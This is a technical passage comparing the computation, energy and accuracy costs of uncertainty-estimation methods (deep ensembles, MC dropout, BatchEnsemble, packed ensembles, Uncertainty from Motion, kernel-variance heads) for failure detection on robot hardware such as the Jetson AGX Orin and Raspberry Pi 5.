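The cost model fits these figures well. Each of the nine extra members in the larger ensemble takes 28 milliseconds and 138 megabytes, and drawing 7.4 watts for 252 milliseconds uses 1.86 joules.

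FastDepth uses about a ninth of the larger network's memory but takes 44% of its time. Ten copies need 158 megabytes, little more than one copy of the larger network, and take 124 milliseconds per image.

Speed is a bigger problem than memory on this computer. The AGX Orin in *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) has 64 gigabytes of memory, and all ten copies of the larger network would fill about 2% of it. But the ensemble can process only 3.6 images per second. Keeping up with a camera taking 30 images per second would require more than eight such GPUs, drawing about 62 watts in total.

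Sudhakar and colleagues compared the ensemble with several other methods on 100 indoor video sequences from ScanNet, after training all the networks on another indoor dataset. The members of a BatchEnsemble share most of their weights. Evidential learning trains one network to output an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The last row is for a single network that predicts only the noise variance.

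| Method | Added energy | Added memory | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | 1,857 mJ | 1,245 MB | 1.33 ± 0.17 | 0.17 |
| MC dropout, ten passes | 1,854 mJ | 0.01 MB | 3.87 ± 0.47 | 0.24 |
| BatchEnsemble of ten | 1,580 mJ | 2 MB | 2.15 ± 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Evidential learning | 30 mJ | 0.03 MB | 3.51 ± 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Predicted noise only | 10 mJ | 0.01 MB | 4.10 ± 0.50 | 0.24 |

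Lower is better in every column. The negative log-likelihood is the Gaussian loss used to train ensemble members, here averaged over test pixels. The calibration error is computed for the predicted probability that a depth is within 25% of the true value. Both metrics use the total uncertainty, so they do not isolate the epistemic part.

The ensemble had clearly the best negative log-likelihood. MC dropout used as much energy as the ensemble, but it scored barely differently from the network whose only uncertainty estimate was of noise, and that network added less than a hundredth as much energy use. Running ten dropout passes would therefore not justify the extra battery use for this task.

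The dropout passes may have used more energy than necessary. Dropout was active only in the decoder, the second half of the network, so the first half produced the same result in every pass and needed to run only once. The measured energy suggests that the whole network ran each time.

### What running members in parallel saves

A processor can run several members at once, but this saves time only if one member leaves part of the processor idle. Two limits apply to each pass:

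$$t\;\ge\;\max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\;\frac{\text{bytes read from memory}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

*Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* lists the AGX Orin at 42 trillion operations per second and 204 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so it can perform about 206 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. For one input, a fully connected layer with 16-bit weights performs only one operation per byte, because it reads two bytes for each weight and does one multiplication and one addition with it. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time while weights are read from memory.

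In such a layer, ten dropout samples take barely longer than one when run as a batch, because the processor reads each weight once and uses it ten times. With an ensemble of ten, the processor has to read ten times as many bytes because each member has its own weights.

A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, applies the same weights at every position in the image. With 56 by 56 positions, it reads each weight once and uses it 3,136 times. One input is therefore enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, so ten samples take about ten times as long as one.

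Klein's timings on two Arm processors follow this pattern. The table gives the time to process a batch of small images with compiled networks.

| Network | Processor | 10 images | 100 images | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Cortex-A76 | 0.071 ms | 0.230 ms | 3.2× |
| Fully connected | Cortex-A72 | 0.186 ms | 1.134 ms | 6.1× |
| Convolutional (LeNet-5) | Cortex-A76 | 0.347 ms | 3.131 ms | 9.0× |
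| Convolutional (LeNet-5) | Cortex-A72 | 0.754 ms | 9.524 ms | 12.6× |

In the best case, a batch with ten times as many images took only 3.2 times as long to process. For the convolutional network on the older processor, the larger batch took longer per image, perhaps because the batch's intermediate results no longer fitted in the fast on-chip memory.

On the Orin, reading the depth network's 138 megabytes of weights takes at least 0.7 of the 27 milliseconds, so sharing weights between dropout passes could save very little time. Memory bandwidth matters more for large manipulation policies. The weights of π0.5, the policy from the previous section, take up 7.2 gigabytes, and the Orin needs at least 35 milliseconds to read them once. A second trained copy would add at least another 35 milliseconds, even if the arithmetic took no time. Nvidia's newer Jetson Thor has about six times the Orin's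 estimated arithmetic speed but only a third more bandwidth, so it would still need 26 milliseconds to read each copy.

Parallel execution also saves less energy than time. The processor still performs every operation, but it spends less time drawing idle power.

### Smaller computers

Some robots are too small for a Jetson. *Enabling DNN Uncertainty Onboard a Test Platform for Resource-Constrained Robots*, a 2026 MIT poster by Wiley, Sudhakar and colleagues, describes a 130-gram car with a Raspberry Pi 5. FastDepth took 140 milliseconds per image on the Pi's main processor, compared with 12 on the Orin. FastDepth used 60% of the Pi's processor, which left too little capacity for an uncertainty estimate.

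Moving the network to an accelerator built into the car's camera reduced the time to 36 milliseconds and the energy from 0.5 to 0.1 joules. The accelerator has an 8-megabyte limit, so the weights were stored in 8 bits each instead of 32, which shrank the network from 16 to 4 megabytes. Accuracy fell only from 59.8% to 59.6%. An ensemble of ten such networks would need 40 megabytes, so it would not fit even if there were time to run all ten.

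Klein's experiments show how much of the sampling time can come from software. On a Cortex-A76, the type of processor in the Raspberry Pi 5, 30 samples from a Bayesian LeNet-5 took 801 milliseconds for a batch of ten images. One pass of the compiled ordinary network took 0.347 milliseconds, about 2,300 times less. The number of samples accounts for a factor of 30 and compiling the ordinary network for another factor of nine. The remaining factor of about eight probably comes from drawing random weights and from the general-purpose software Klein used for the Bayesian network. Thirty passes of the compiled network would take about 10 milliseconds, plus the time to draw the weights.

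Microcontrollers, the tiny chips in sensors and simple devices, have much less memory still. *TCUQ* (2025) tested networks on a larger and a smaller microcontroller. A deep ensemble for CIFAR-10 photographs did not fit on the smaller chip, though one for recognising spoken commands did. The comparison excluded MC dropout because that method needs a special dropout module that is impractical on these chips. *SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) also found that competing methods often exceeded the memory limit.

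On microcontrollers, memory seems to rule out ensembles before time does. The ensembles that fit in memory were not especially slow. On the larger chip, the single-pass method in *TCUQ* took 22% less time than the deep ensemble, and Lamaakal and colleagues typically measured times 25% to 35% shorter than those of ensemble methods. An ensemble of several full-size networks should take several times as long as one network, so these ensembles were probably made of small networks.

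### How far the robot moves while it waits

A moving robot covers some distance before an alarm can take effect. If it drives at speed *v*, waits a time *T* for the score and then brakes with deceleration *a*, it stops after

$$d=v\,T+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A robot moving at 2 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared stops in 1 metre. The table adds the distance the robot covers during computation, assuming that ensemble members run one after another.

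| Networks and computer | Time | Distance before the score | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50-Monodepth2, AGX Orin | 27 ms | 0.05 m | 1.05 m |
| Ten FastDepth, AGX Orin | 124 ms | 0.25 m | 1.25 m |
| Ten ResNet50-Monodepth2, AGX Orin | 279 ms | 0.56 m | 1.56 m |
| One FastDepth, Raspberry Pi 5 processor | 140 ms | 0.28 m | 1.28 m |
| Ten FastDepth, Raspberry Pi 5 processor | 1,400 ms | 2.8 m | 3.8 m |

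Half a metre matters in a corridor, though it may not in an empty car park. If the robot can't see obstacles more than 1.5 metres away, it can drive at most 2.4 metres per second to stop in time with a 27-millisecond delay, and 1.95 metres per second with a 279-millisecond delay.

The delay can be longer because an obstacle may appear just after the camera has taken an image. If the computer finishes each image before taking the next, the robot may then have to wait for two full cycles. With ten of the larger networks, it would travel 1.1 metres before the alarm. Smoothing the score adds further delay. In the earlier example, averaging over ten checks delayed the alarm by five checks. With the ensemble, five checks take 1.4 seconds and the robot travels 2.8 metres, compared with 0.14 seconds and 0.27 metres with one network.

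The robot does not always have to wait for the whole ensemble before it moves. It can steer by the first member's depth map after 27 milliseconds while the other nine are still running, so only the alarm is delayed. This does not work for planners like that of Kahn and colleagues, because they need the disagreement among members to choose a movement.

### Battery life

Battery life usually falls less than in proportion to the number of passes, because the computer also draws power when idle. *Intra-DP* (2025) measured robots with a Jetson Xavier NX, an older and smaller board. Excluding the motors, a robot drew 13.35 watts with the GPU fully busy and 4.04 watts on standby. The computer's 21.6 watt-hour battery lasts up to 1.6 hours under continuous computation.

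Suppose one network keeps the GPU busy for a tenth of the time. The average power is then about 5 watts, and the battery lasts 4.3 hours. An ensemble of ten would keep the GPU busy all the time and drain the battery 2.7 times as fast, in 1.6 hours. If motors drawing 50 watts used the same battery, the ensemble would shorten the running time by only 13%. The extra energy use is therefore a stronger reason to avoid ensembles on a tiny car or drone than on a heavy ground robot.

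### The claim that ensembles are too expensive

Wang and colleagues write that ensembles and Bayesian networks are often "too computationally intensive for real-time navigation with limited compute", which is one reason they built their own detector into the navigation policy. They support this claim by citing the paper by Xu and colleagues on detecting failures without failure data. They did not measure the computation themselves, as none of the detectors they compared was an ensemble.

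That paper does not time an ensemble either. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out because an earlier study had found that another method worked better and because they considered the computation required "prohibitively high". They did time STAC, a detector that samples 256 action sequences from a single policy at each step and checks whether they are consistent with the previous step's samples. STAC took 1.45 seconds per step on an A6000, a workstation GPU, while their own score took 0.033 to 0.04 seconds.

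The 1.45 seconds is for hundreds of samples from one manipulation policy. An ensemble for navigation might need five passes of a different network, so the figure is a poor guide to the resources it would need.

Xu and colleagues' own score is more informative because it comes from one pass of a network with the same architecture as the policy's action generator. One pass of a second action generator should therefore take about as long, although a separately trained policy would also have to process the camera images again. Comparing two policies might well be practical on that GPU if it needed only one such pass.

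In 2018, Lee and colleagues ran a heavier workload on a real vehicle. Their car made 30 predictions, ten from each of three networks, 20 times per second on a GeForce GTX 1050, a consumer graphics card. Each of the two image networks had about 30 million weights, which take up roughly 120 megabytes as 32-bit numbers, close to the 138 megabytes of the depth network on the Orin. But their images measured only 64 by 128 pixels, less than a sixth of the pixel count of the depth network's images. They also copied each image ten times and processed the copies as one batch.

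Lütjens and colleagues wrote that bootstrapped ensembles have no significant computational cost because the members can run in parallel. This is wrong in general, since parallel members still need memory, energy and idle processor capacity, but the timing they reported supports it for their own networks. Their five networks took an average of 32 milliseconds to make all 100 predictions on a cloud computer with two virtual processors. Each network had a single layer of 16 recurrent units and took positions and velocities as inputs instead of images. Networks this small can make a hundred predictions quickly even without much parallel hardware.

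The claim is therefore too general. It holds for ten ResNet50 depth networks running at video rate on an AGX Orin, but not for small networks that process positions or low-resolution images. Wang and colleagues ran their policies on an AGX Orin, so they could have tested the claim for their robot by timing two or five copies of a policy on it.

### How many passes fit

The number of passes also depends on how often the robot needs a score and what else the processor has to do. If the robot processes *f* images per second and other tasks use a share *u* of the processor, the number of sequential passes per image can be at most

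$$M\le\frac{1-u}{t\,f}$$

The table applies this to the timings above. A zero means that not even one network can keep up.

| Network and computer | Time per pass | 30 images per second | 10 images per second | 10 per second, half the processor free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-Monodepth2, AGX Orin | 27 ms | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FastDepth, AGX Orin | 12 ms | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Fruit detector, Orin Nano, PyTorch | 29 ms | 1 | 3 | 1 |
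| Fruit detector, Orin Nano, compiled, 16-bit | 6.2 ms | 5 | 16 | 8 |
| FastDepth, Raspberry Pi 5 processor | 140 ms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16-unit recurrent network, two virtual processors | 0.32 ms | 104 | 312 | 156 |

The last column is often the most realistic, because a mobile robot also has to build a map, estimate its own position and plan a route. An ensemble that meets its deadlines on an otherwise idle board could miss them once these other tasks are running.

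Large manipulation policies are slow, but they make fewer decisions. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* lists the Jetson Thor, but not the AGX Orin it also tested, among the platforms that can run policies about five times per second, or 200 milliseconds per decision. In Römer and colleagues' tests on a desktop GPU, checking a policy against a second ensemble member took 1.53 times as long as running the policy alone. If that ratio carried over to the Thor, a checked decision would take about 300 milliseconds, which is fast enough for an arm that makes one decision per second but too slow for one that needs five.

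A robot can also run the full ensemble on only some of its images. Suppose one member of the larger depth network's ensemble processes ten images per second on the Orin, and the other nine members run only on every tenth image. The GPU then averages 1.9 passes per image, which takes about half of its time. But a new problem could go unchecked for up to a second, during which a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 2 metres.

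## Getting disagreement between models with less computation

An ensemble can measure disagreement without running ten complete networks on every image. Its members can share layers or weights, one network can be trained to imitate them, or the members can run one at a time on successive video frames. Most of these shortcuts make the members more alike, which reduces the disagreement that a monitor relies on.

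### Repeating only the last layers

A sub-ensemble runs the first part of the network, called the trunk, once for each image and repeats only the last layers. If the repeated part accounts for a fraction *r* of the multiplications in a forward pass, *M* members cost

$$(1-r)+M\,r\ \text{ passes}$$

With *r* = 10%, ten members take 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 passes instead of 10. If engineers could split the larger depth network from the previous section this way, ten members would take about 51 milliseconds per image on the Orin instead of 279.

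Valdenegro-Toro (2019), in *Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification*, trained one full network, froze all but its last layers, and then trained more copies of those layers on the same data from new random starts. The sub-ensembles needed 1.5 to 2.5 times fewer arithmetic operations than full ensembles for ResNet-20, and 5 to 15 times fewer for a network whose last layers account for little of its computation. ResNet-20 has three groups of layers that require roughly equal amounts of computation. If only the last group is repeated, 15 members still require as much computation as 5.7 passes through the full network, so the saving cannot exceed a factor of about 2.6.

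Valdenegro-Toro also trained networks on pictures of house numbers and tested whether the entropy of the averaged prediction was higher for CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the AUROC.

| Members | Sub-ensemble | Full ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.655 | 0.787 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.986 |
| 10 | 0.971 | 0.994 |
| 15 | 0.973 | 0.996 |

Fifteen sets of last layers did slightly worse than five full networks. The top row compares two single networks of the same design, so the 0.13 difference between them must come from random variation in training. A sub-ensemble is more affected by this variation because all its members depend on one trunk. Over ten training runs, the sub-ensemble's error correlated strongly with its trunk's error.

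Feature collapse is a more serious problem for failure detection. If the shared trunk gives a glass table the same features as open floor, every member receives the same input for both, so adding members does not help. A full ensemble is less prone to this because its members do not share a trunk.

Klein tested repulsive last-layer ensembles, which add a training term that pushes the members' predictions apart. Engineers can add these last layers to an already trained network. The ensembles had the fastest inference of all the methods Klein compared. The extra term cannot restore details that the shared trunk has discarded, but sharing a trunk can still work well on familiar inputs. For example, in the ANYmal motion model that Singh tested, five heads share one network, and their disagreement ranked the model's errors accurately.

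### Sharing weights between members

BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, introduced, runs every layer for every member but stores most of the weights only once. If *W* is the shared weight matrix of a layer, member *i* uses

$$W_i=W\circ\big(r_i\,s_i^{\top}\big)$$

where ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The vector *r*ᵢ has one number for each output of the layer, and *s*ᵢ has one for each input. Their product is a matrix of rank one, which means that every row is a multiple of the same row.

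A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds only 1,024 numbers. Ten members therefore need about 272,000 numbers instead of 2.6 million. The arithmetic does not shrink in the same way:

$$W_i\,x=r_i\circ\big(W\,(s_i\circ x)\big)$$

Each member scales the input by its own *s*ᵢ before multiplying it by *W*. The ten scaled inputs differ, so the processor has to do ten matrix multiplications, as it would for a full ensemble.

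Wen and colleagues report that a four-member BatchEnsemble ran three times as fast as an ordinary ensemble. BatchEnsemble processes all the members as one batch, which saves time on hardware with spare capacity. *TabM* (2024) also notes that parallel execution can keep the running time well below that of separate passes. *Split-Ensemble* (2023) argues that such methods cannot reduce the computation because each member still runs. This does not contradict the speedups, because it concerns the number of operations rather than the running time.

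A robot's computer often has no spare capacity, because convolutional layers can keep the processor busy with a single image. On the Orin, a BatchEnsemble of ten depth networks used only 15% less additional energy than a full ensemble. BatchEnsemble should save more time in fully connected layers.

### Whether BatchEnsemble members disagree

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, 2026) point out that dividing one BatchEnsemble member's weights by another's, entry by entry, always gives a matrix of rank one. Most pairs of independently trained networks lack this property, so a BatchEnsemble can represent only a tiny fraction of possible ensembles. Networks with closely related weights can still behave differently, so this does not prove that the members make similar predictions.

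They therefore trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and used images of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. Each method used four ensemble members or four forward passes. They measured disagreement as mutual information, averaged over the images.

| Method | Disagreement on CIFAR-10 | Disagreement on house numbers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | – | – | 0.893 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.888 |
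| MC dropout | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.277 | 0.924 |

BatchEnsemble detected unfamiliar images no better than a single network, as measured by an AUROC based on the highest average softmax probability rather than on disagreement between members. The members barely disagreed, but their disagreement rose about fivefold on the unfamiliar images, so it might work better as a score than its small size suggests.

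In a second test with small networks for handwritten digits, BatchEnsemble's members had nearly identical weights and almost never chose different digits, even for pictures of clothing. BatchEnsemble also saved little training time on CIFAR-10, taking 61 minutes compared with 75 for the full ensemble and 15 for one network.

Zamyatin and colleagues acknowledge that Wen and colleagues used larger networks and trained them for much longer. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*. On tabular and time series data, BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles and outperformed MC dropout. In one test, they trained models to predict Californian house prices but held back the homes with extreme values of two inputs. On those homes, the epistemic variance rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and to 0.386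 for the deep ensemble.

BatchEnsemble's smaller increase was not necessarily worse, because even its total variance of 0.111 was too large on average. Both methods had a mean squared error of only about 0.03 on the unfamiliar homes. Based on these results, BatchEnsemble is a reasonable choice for small networks that process positions and velocities. For camera images, a team should first check that the ensemble members disagree at all.

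### Making each member smaller

Packed ensembles reduce computation by using smaller members. *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage et al., 2022) divides the channels of each layer into groups and connects each group only to the corresponding group in the next layer. This grouped convolution runs several networks that share no weights in one forward pass.

If each of *M* members has α/*M* times the width of the original network, the packed layer has

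$$M\left(\frac{\alpha}{M}\right)^2\frac1\gamma=\frac{\alpha^2}{M\gamma}$$

times as many weights as the original layer, where γ is the number of further groups within each member. With four members, α = 2 and γ = 1, each member is half as wide as the original and has a quarter of its weights, so the four together are as large as one ordinary network. Setting γ = 2 halves the number again. Real savings are smaller because some layers do not shrink by the full amount.

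The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with four members in each ensemble and house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs.

| Method | Weights | Multiplications per image | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 23.5 million | 1.30 billion | 95.1% | 91.9% |
| BatchEnsemble | 23.6 million | 5.19 billion | 93.9% | 91.3% |
| Packed ensemble | 14.6 million | 1.00 billion | 95.9% | 95.2% |
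| Deep ensemble | 94.1 million | 5.19 billion | 96.0% | 94.7% |

The packed ensemble matched the deep ensemble with about a fifth of the arithmetic, which is less than a single ordinary network uses. The AUROC again comes from softmax confidence, so it does not separately measure disagreement between the members.

Packing works best when the original network is larger than the task requires. With the smaller ResNet-18, the packed ensemble was 94.3% accurate and the deep ensemble 95.1%. Networks that engineers have already slimmed down for robots, such as FastDepth, may have little capacity left to divide. Fewer multiplications also do not guarantee a shorter running time. EfficientNet and RegNetY, the two designs that were unexpectedly slow on the Orin, both use grouped convolutions.

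Skipping some layers at random also reduces the computation in each pass. Yao, Hadjivelichkov and colleagues (2024) did this in *Balancing Calibration and Performance* with a network that labels road scenes, skipping deeper blocks of layers more often. Over ten passes, the calibration error was 54% lower than for one ordinary pass, and the labelling was just as accurate. MC dropout reduced the calibration error by 74% but made the labels less accurate. If the chance of skipping a block rises with depth from zero to one half, a pass skips a quarter of the blocks on average, so ten passes still take about as much computation as seven or eight ordinary ones.

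### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of other networks, the teachers. The robot then needs only one forward pass, but engineers still have to train the whole ensemble first.

A student usually learns the teachers' average prediction, which does not show how much they disagree. In the collision example from the first section, the student would learn the same output, 0.5, for every row of the table. To preserve the disagreement, it needs an extra output that predicts the teachers' variance, or a separate set of outputs for each teacher.

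*Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) uses a BatchEnsemble as the student and trains each member to match a different teacher. This gives the members different targets, which ordinary BatchEnsemble training does not. But the robot still has to run every member, so the method saves memory but little computation.

The student also learns about disagreement only from the inputs used for distillation. The teachers nearly agree on their own training data, so a student distilled only on that data has little disagreement to learn from. In the straight-line example, a student distilled on the single training point can match the teachers there by predicting zero spread everywhere.

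Engineers can add unlabelled images from other places to the student's training set, because the teachers supply the targets. The student still has to extrapolate when an image is unlike those it was trained on. Sudhakar and colleagues note that methods that train a single network to predict epistemic uncertainty, including distillation, are typically less robust than ensembles when conditions change.

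### Passing means and variances through the layers

A Gaussian variational network normally needs about 30 forward passes, each with newly sampled weights. The probabilistic forward pass, which Klein adapted to embedded processors, replaces them with one pass that calculates each unit's mean and variance directly.

Suppose a unit adds up its inputs after multiplying each by a weight. Input *i* has mean μᵢ and variance *v*ᵢ, and its weight has mean *m*ᵢ and variance *s*ᵢ². If all of them are independent, the result *y* has

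$$\mathbb{E}[y]=\sum_i m_i\mu_i,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[y]=\sum_i\big(m_i^2v_i+s_i^2\mu_i^2+s_i^2v_i\big)$$

For a single input with mean 3 and variance 1, and a weight with mean 2 and variance 0.25, the output has mean 6 and variance 4 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 6.5.

Nonlinear functions need an approximation. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so its output for a Gaussian input is not Gaussian. The method calculates the mean and variance of the true output and continues with a Gaussian with that mean and variance. For instance, an input with mean 0 and variance 1 becomes a Gaussian with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34.

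Tracking only means and variances ignores correlations between units. Suppose two units carry the same uncertain value, with variance 1. The true variance is 4 if the next layer adds them and 0 if it subtracts one from the other, but the formula gives 2 in both cases. The method also starts from independent Gaussians over the weights, so it tends to underestimate uncertainty in gaps between training data.

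Klein wrote optimised versions of these calculations for TVM, a compiler for neural networks. On embedded Arm processors, they ran several orders of magnitude faster than a straightforward implementation with random draws. The formulas alone account for only about a factor of ten, because they use about three multiplications per weight, compared with 30 for 30 draws. The rest presumably comes from compiling the network and no longer generating random weights.

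The LeNet-5 timings in the previous section suggest that much of the gain may come from compilation. If a compiled probabilistic pass took three times as long as a compiled ordinary pass, it would need about 1 millisecond for ten images. That would be almost 800 times faster than the sampled version, but only ten times faster than 30 compiled ordinary passes.

### Taking turns across video frames

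A moving camera usually sees the same object in many consecutive images. Ensemble members can therefore take turns, with one member processing each image, and a monitor can compare their predictions for the same place. Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman, in *Uncertainty from Motion for DNN Monocular Depth Estimation*, introduced this method in 2022 under the name Uncertainty from Motion (UfM). For each image, the robot does the following:

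1. Run the next member in the rotation, which predicts a depth and a noise variance for every pixel.
2. Use the camera's movement since the last image to calculate where each stored 3D point should now appear.
3. If a stored point falls on a pixel, merge the new prediction into that point's running mean and variance. Otherwise, store a new point.
4. Use the variance of each point's depth as the total uncertainty of its pixel.

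The merging formula is the same as for an ordinary ensemble, but it combines *K* views of a point instead of *M* predictions for one image. Suppose three views give distances of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.9 metres from the camera's present position to a point on a wall, each with a noise variance of 0.01 square metres. The mean is 2.33 metres, the variance between views is 0.16 square metres and the total variance is 0.17 square metres.

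On eight video sequences, UfM used 11.3% of the energy of a ten-member ensemble and gave uncertainty estimates of similar quality. It processed 32 images per second on a desktop GPU, compared with 5 for the ensemble.

The stored points became a problem on smaller computers because a single room can produce millions of them. On the Orin, updating them took 128 milliseconds per image, about half as long as running the nine extra ensemble members. Keeping only 100,000 points cut the time to 59 milliseconds, but the robot then lost its records of places it had already seen.

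### Comparing regions instead of points

UfM\*, the 2026 successor by Sudhakar and colleagues, groups neighbouring pixels into regions and summarises each region as a 3D Gaussian, whose mean is the region's position and whose covariance describes its size and shape. Representing one room took only 695 Gaussians.

The robot projects the stored Gaussians onto the new image and matches those that overlap with new ones there. It does not require them to be close in 3D, because a region that has jumped from two metres away to four is exactly what the monitor should find. It then scores each matched pair by their squared Wasserstein distance. In one dimension, this is

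$$W^2=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$$

If part of a chair first appears at 2.0 metres with a spread of 0.1, and then at 2.5 metres with a spread of 0.3, the score is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 square metres. The robot keeps a running average of this score for each region and adds that average to the variance of the pixels in that region.

UfM\* can work without an ensemble because it also measures how a single network's predictions for the same chair change as the camera moves. The table compares several versions on the 100 indoor sequences from the previous section. Each UfM\* version runs one network per image.

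| Method | Added energy | Added memory | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten, all run on every image | 1,857 mJ | 1,245 MB | 1.33 ± 0.17 | 0.17 |
| UfM\*, ten networks taking turns | 66 mJ | 1,245 MB | 0.96 ± 0.19 | 0.12 |
| UfM\*, BatchEnsemble members taking turns | 123 mJ | 2 MB | 1.01 ± 0.18 | 0.11 |
| UfM\*, one network | 61 mJ | 0.04 MB | 1.11 ± 0.18 | 0.13 |
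| One network, predicted noise only | 10 mJ | 0.01 MB | 4.10 ± 0.50 | 0.24 |

UfM\* with one network used 3% of the ensemble's energy, and its calibration error was 24% to 28% lower, depending on how Sudhakar and colleagues measured it. Alternating between ten networks improved the results only slightly and required keeping all ten in memory, so most of the benefit came from comparing views rather than models. Running all ten networks on every image and adding UfM\* gave the best negative log-likelihood, 0.72, but used 1,810 millijoules.

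These scores measure total uncertainty, and none of the tests used that uncertainty to trigger an alarm. The ensemble was often overconfident, so some of the improvement could come simply from raising the variance. Sudhakar and colleagues found that UfM\* mainly corrected overconfident errors but also made some accurate predictions look too uncertain. Comparing UfM\* with a baseline that multiplies every variance by the same constant would show how much it matters where the variance increases.

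UfM\* also ran on a miniature car with a Raspberry Pi 5, whose Arm Cortex-A76 processor handled 30 images per second using two cores. A separate chip in the camera ran the depth network. UfM\* used 63 millijoules per image, or about 1.9 watts at that rate, which is roughly as much power as the camera chip used.

### Consistent mistakes and missing views

UfM\* requires an estimate of the camera's motion. Estimates from an ordinary mapping system were good enough in the indoor tests, but adding errors to these estimates made the results worse. The method also assumes that the scene is static. A person walking past may appear in a different place in every image, which looks like disagreement even if every depth prediction is correct.

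The views must also overlap, because a region that the camera has seen only once has no disagreement score. When a robot turns a corner or an obstacle suddenly appears, the monitor therefore has only the predicted noise to use. If ten ensemble members take turns processing 30 images per second, comparing all of them takes a third of a second, during which a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 67 centimetres. A single network produces little disagreement when the robot is stationary, because nearly identical images produce nearly identical predictions. Ensemble members that take turns could still disagree in that case.

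The main weakness of comparing predictions across views is that it can miss an error that is the same in every view. Suppose a network overestimates every distance by 30% while the robot drives towards a wall. It predicts 5.2 metres when the wall is 4 metres away, and 3.9 metres when the wall is 3 metres away. Subtracting the one metre travelled from the first prediction gives 4.2 metres, which differs from the second prediction by only 0.3 metres, although the second prediction is 0.9 metres too long. If every prediction were exactly one metre too long, there would be no difference at all.

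Sudhakar and colleagues found this weakness in the outdoor scenes where the ensemble had also failed. UfM\* still reported comparatively low uncertainty there.

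## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a single forward pass

The methods described so far all compare predictions from several networks, several draws of the weights or several views of a scene. A single-pass method runs the robot's network once and scores how much the input differs from the training data. This takes far less computation, but the network may still predict well on an unfamiliar input. In the few direct comparisons, single-pass scores ranged from about as good as ensembles to much worse.

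### Distance in feature space

A trained network turns each input into a list of features, and inputs that resemble the training data should get features close to those of the training examples. Keller and colleagues use this to score inputs for SmolVLA, one of the manipulation policies described earlier. They add a small calculation, called a kernel-variance head, that reads the policy's features and leaves its actions unchanged. Fitting it takes three steps:

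1. Run the trained policy on observations from its training demonstrations and store the features.
2. Rescale the features so that directions in which they normally vary a lot do not dominate the distances.
3. Calculate the similarity *k* between every pair of stored examples, and factorise the resulting matrix *K* once.

A new input with features *z* then gets the score *u*:

$$k(a,b)=e^{-d^2/2\ell^2},\qquad u(z)=1-\mathbf k^{\top}\big(K+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\,\mathbf k$$

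Here *d* is the distance between two sets of features *a* and *b*, and **k** lists the similarities between the new input and each stored example. The bandwidth ℓ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and λ is a small constant that keeps the score above zero. The score is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model with a prior over functions instead of weights.

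With one stored example and λ = 0.01, the formula reduces to 1 − *k*²/1.01. An input with the same features as the example scores 0.01. The score rises to 0.23 at half a bandwidth from the example, 0.64 at one bandwidth and 0.98 at two. Adding a second stored example one bandwidth from the input, on the opposite side, lowers the score from 0.64 to 0.36.

The last-layer Laplace approximation has a similar formula but measures something slightly different. In the earlier example, 100 training inputs had the features (1, 0). An input at (5, 0) has a Laplace variance of only 0.25 because it points in the same direction as the training features. With a bandwidth of 1, its kernel score is almost 1 because it is far from every stored example. Like the Laplace variance, the kernel score does not depend on the training outputs, so a low score does not mean that the policy learned to act well on that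 input.

Keller and colleagues tested two heads in simulation. The backbone head reads the output of the vision-language model, and the decoder head reads the action expert near the end of generating a chunk. The table compares them with velocity-field disagreement between two trained policies, averaged over three training runs.

| Measure | Backbone head | Decoder head | Two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
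| Rank correlation with task failure | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Success after the score guided 75 requests for demonstrations | 65.7% | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AUROC for altered starting scenes | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Gain from handing uncertain cases to a stronger policy (0 = random choice, 1 = perfect) | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Extra GPU time per round of new demonstrations | 1 min | 12 min | 44 min |
| GPU time to score 500 starting scenes | 0.8 min | 8.9 min | 38.8 min |

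The heads did about as well as the two policies, and the backbone head scored the scenes almost 50 times faster. But the top row is weak evidence, because just counting the demonstrations for each task gave a correlation of 0.82. That test mostly measures whether a score distinguishes tasks the training data covered from tasks it didn't. The altered scenes are more informative because they vary the conditions within each task.

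The factor of 50 also depends on how engineers run the ensemble. Here, the two policies took 4.7 seconds per scene on an RTX 3090 or an A100. In the earlier timings on a newer GPU, comparing SmolVLA with a second policy added only 89 milliseconds per decision. The backbone head would still add less time than the second policy, because the main policy already computes the features the head uses.

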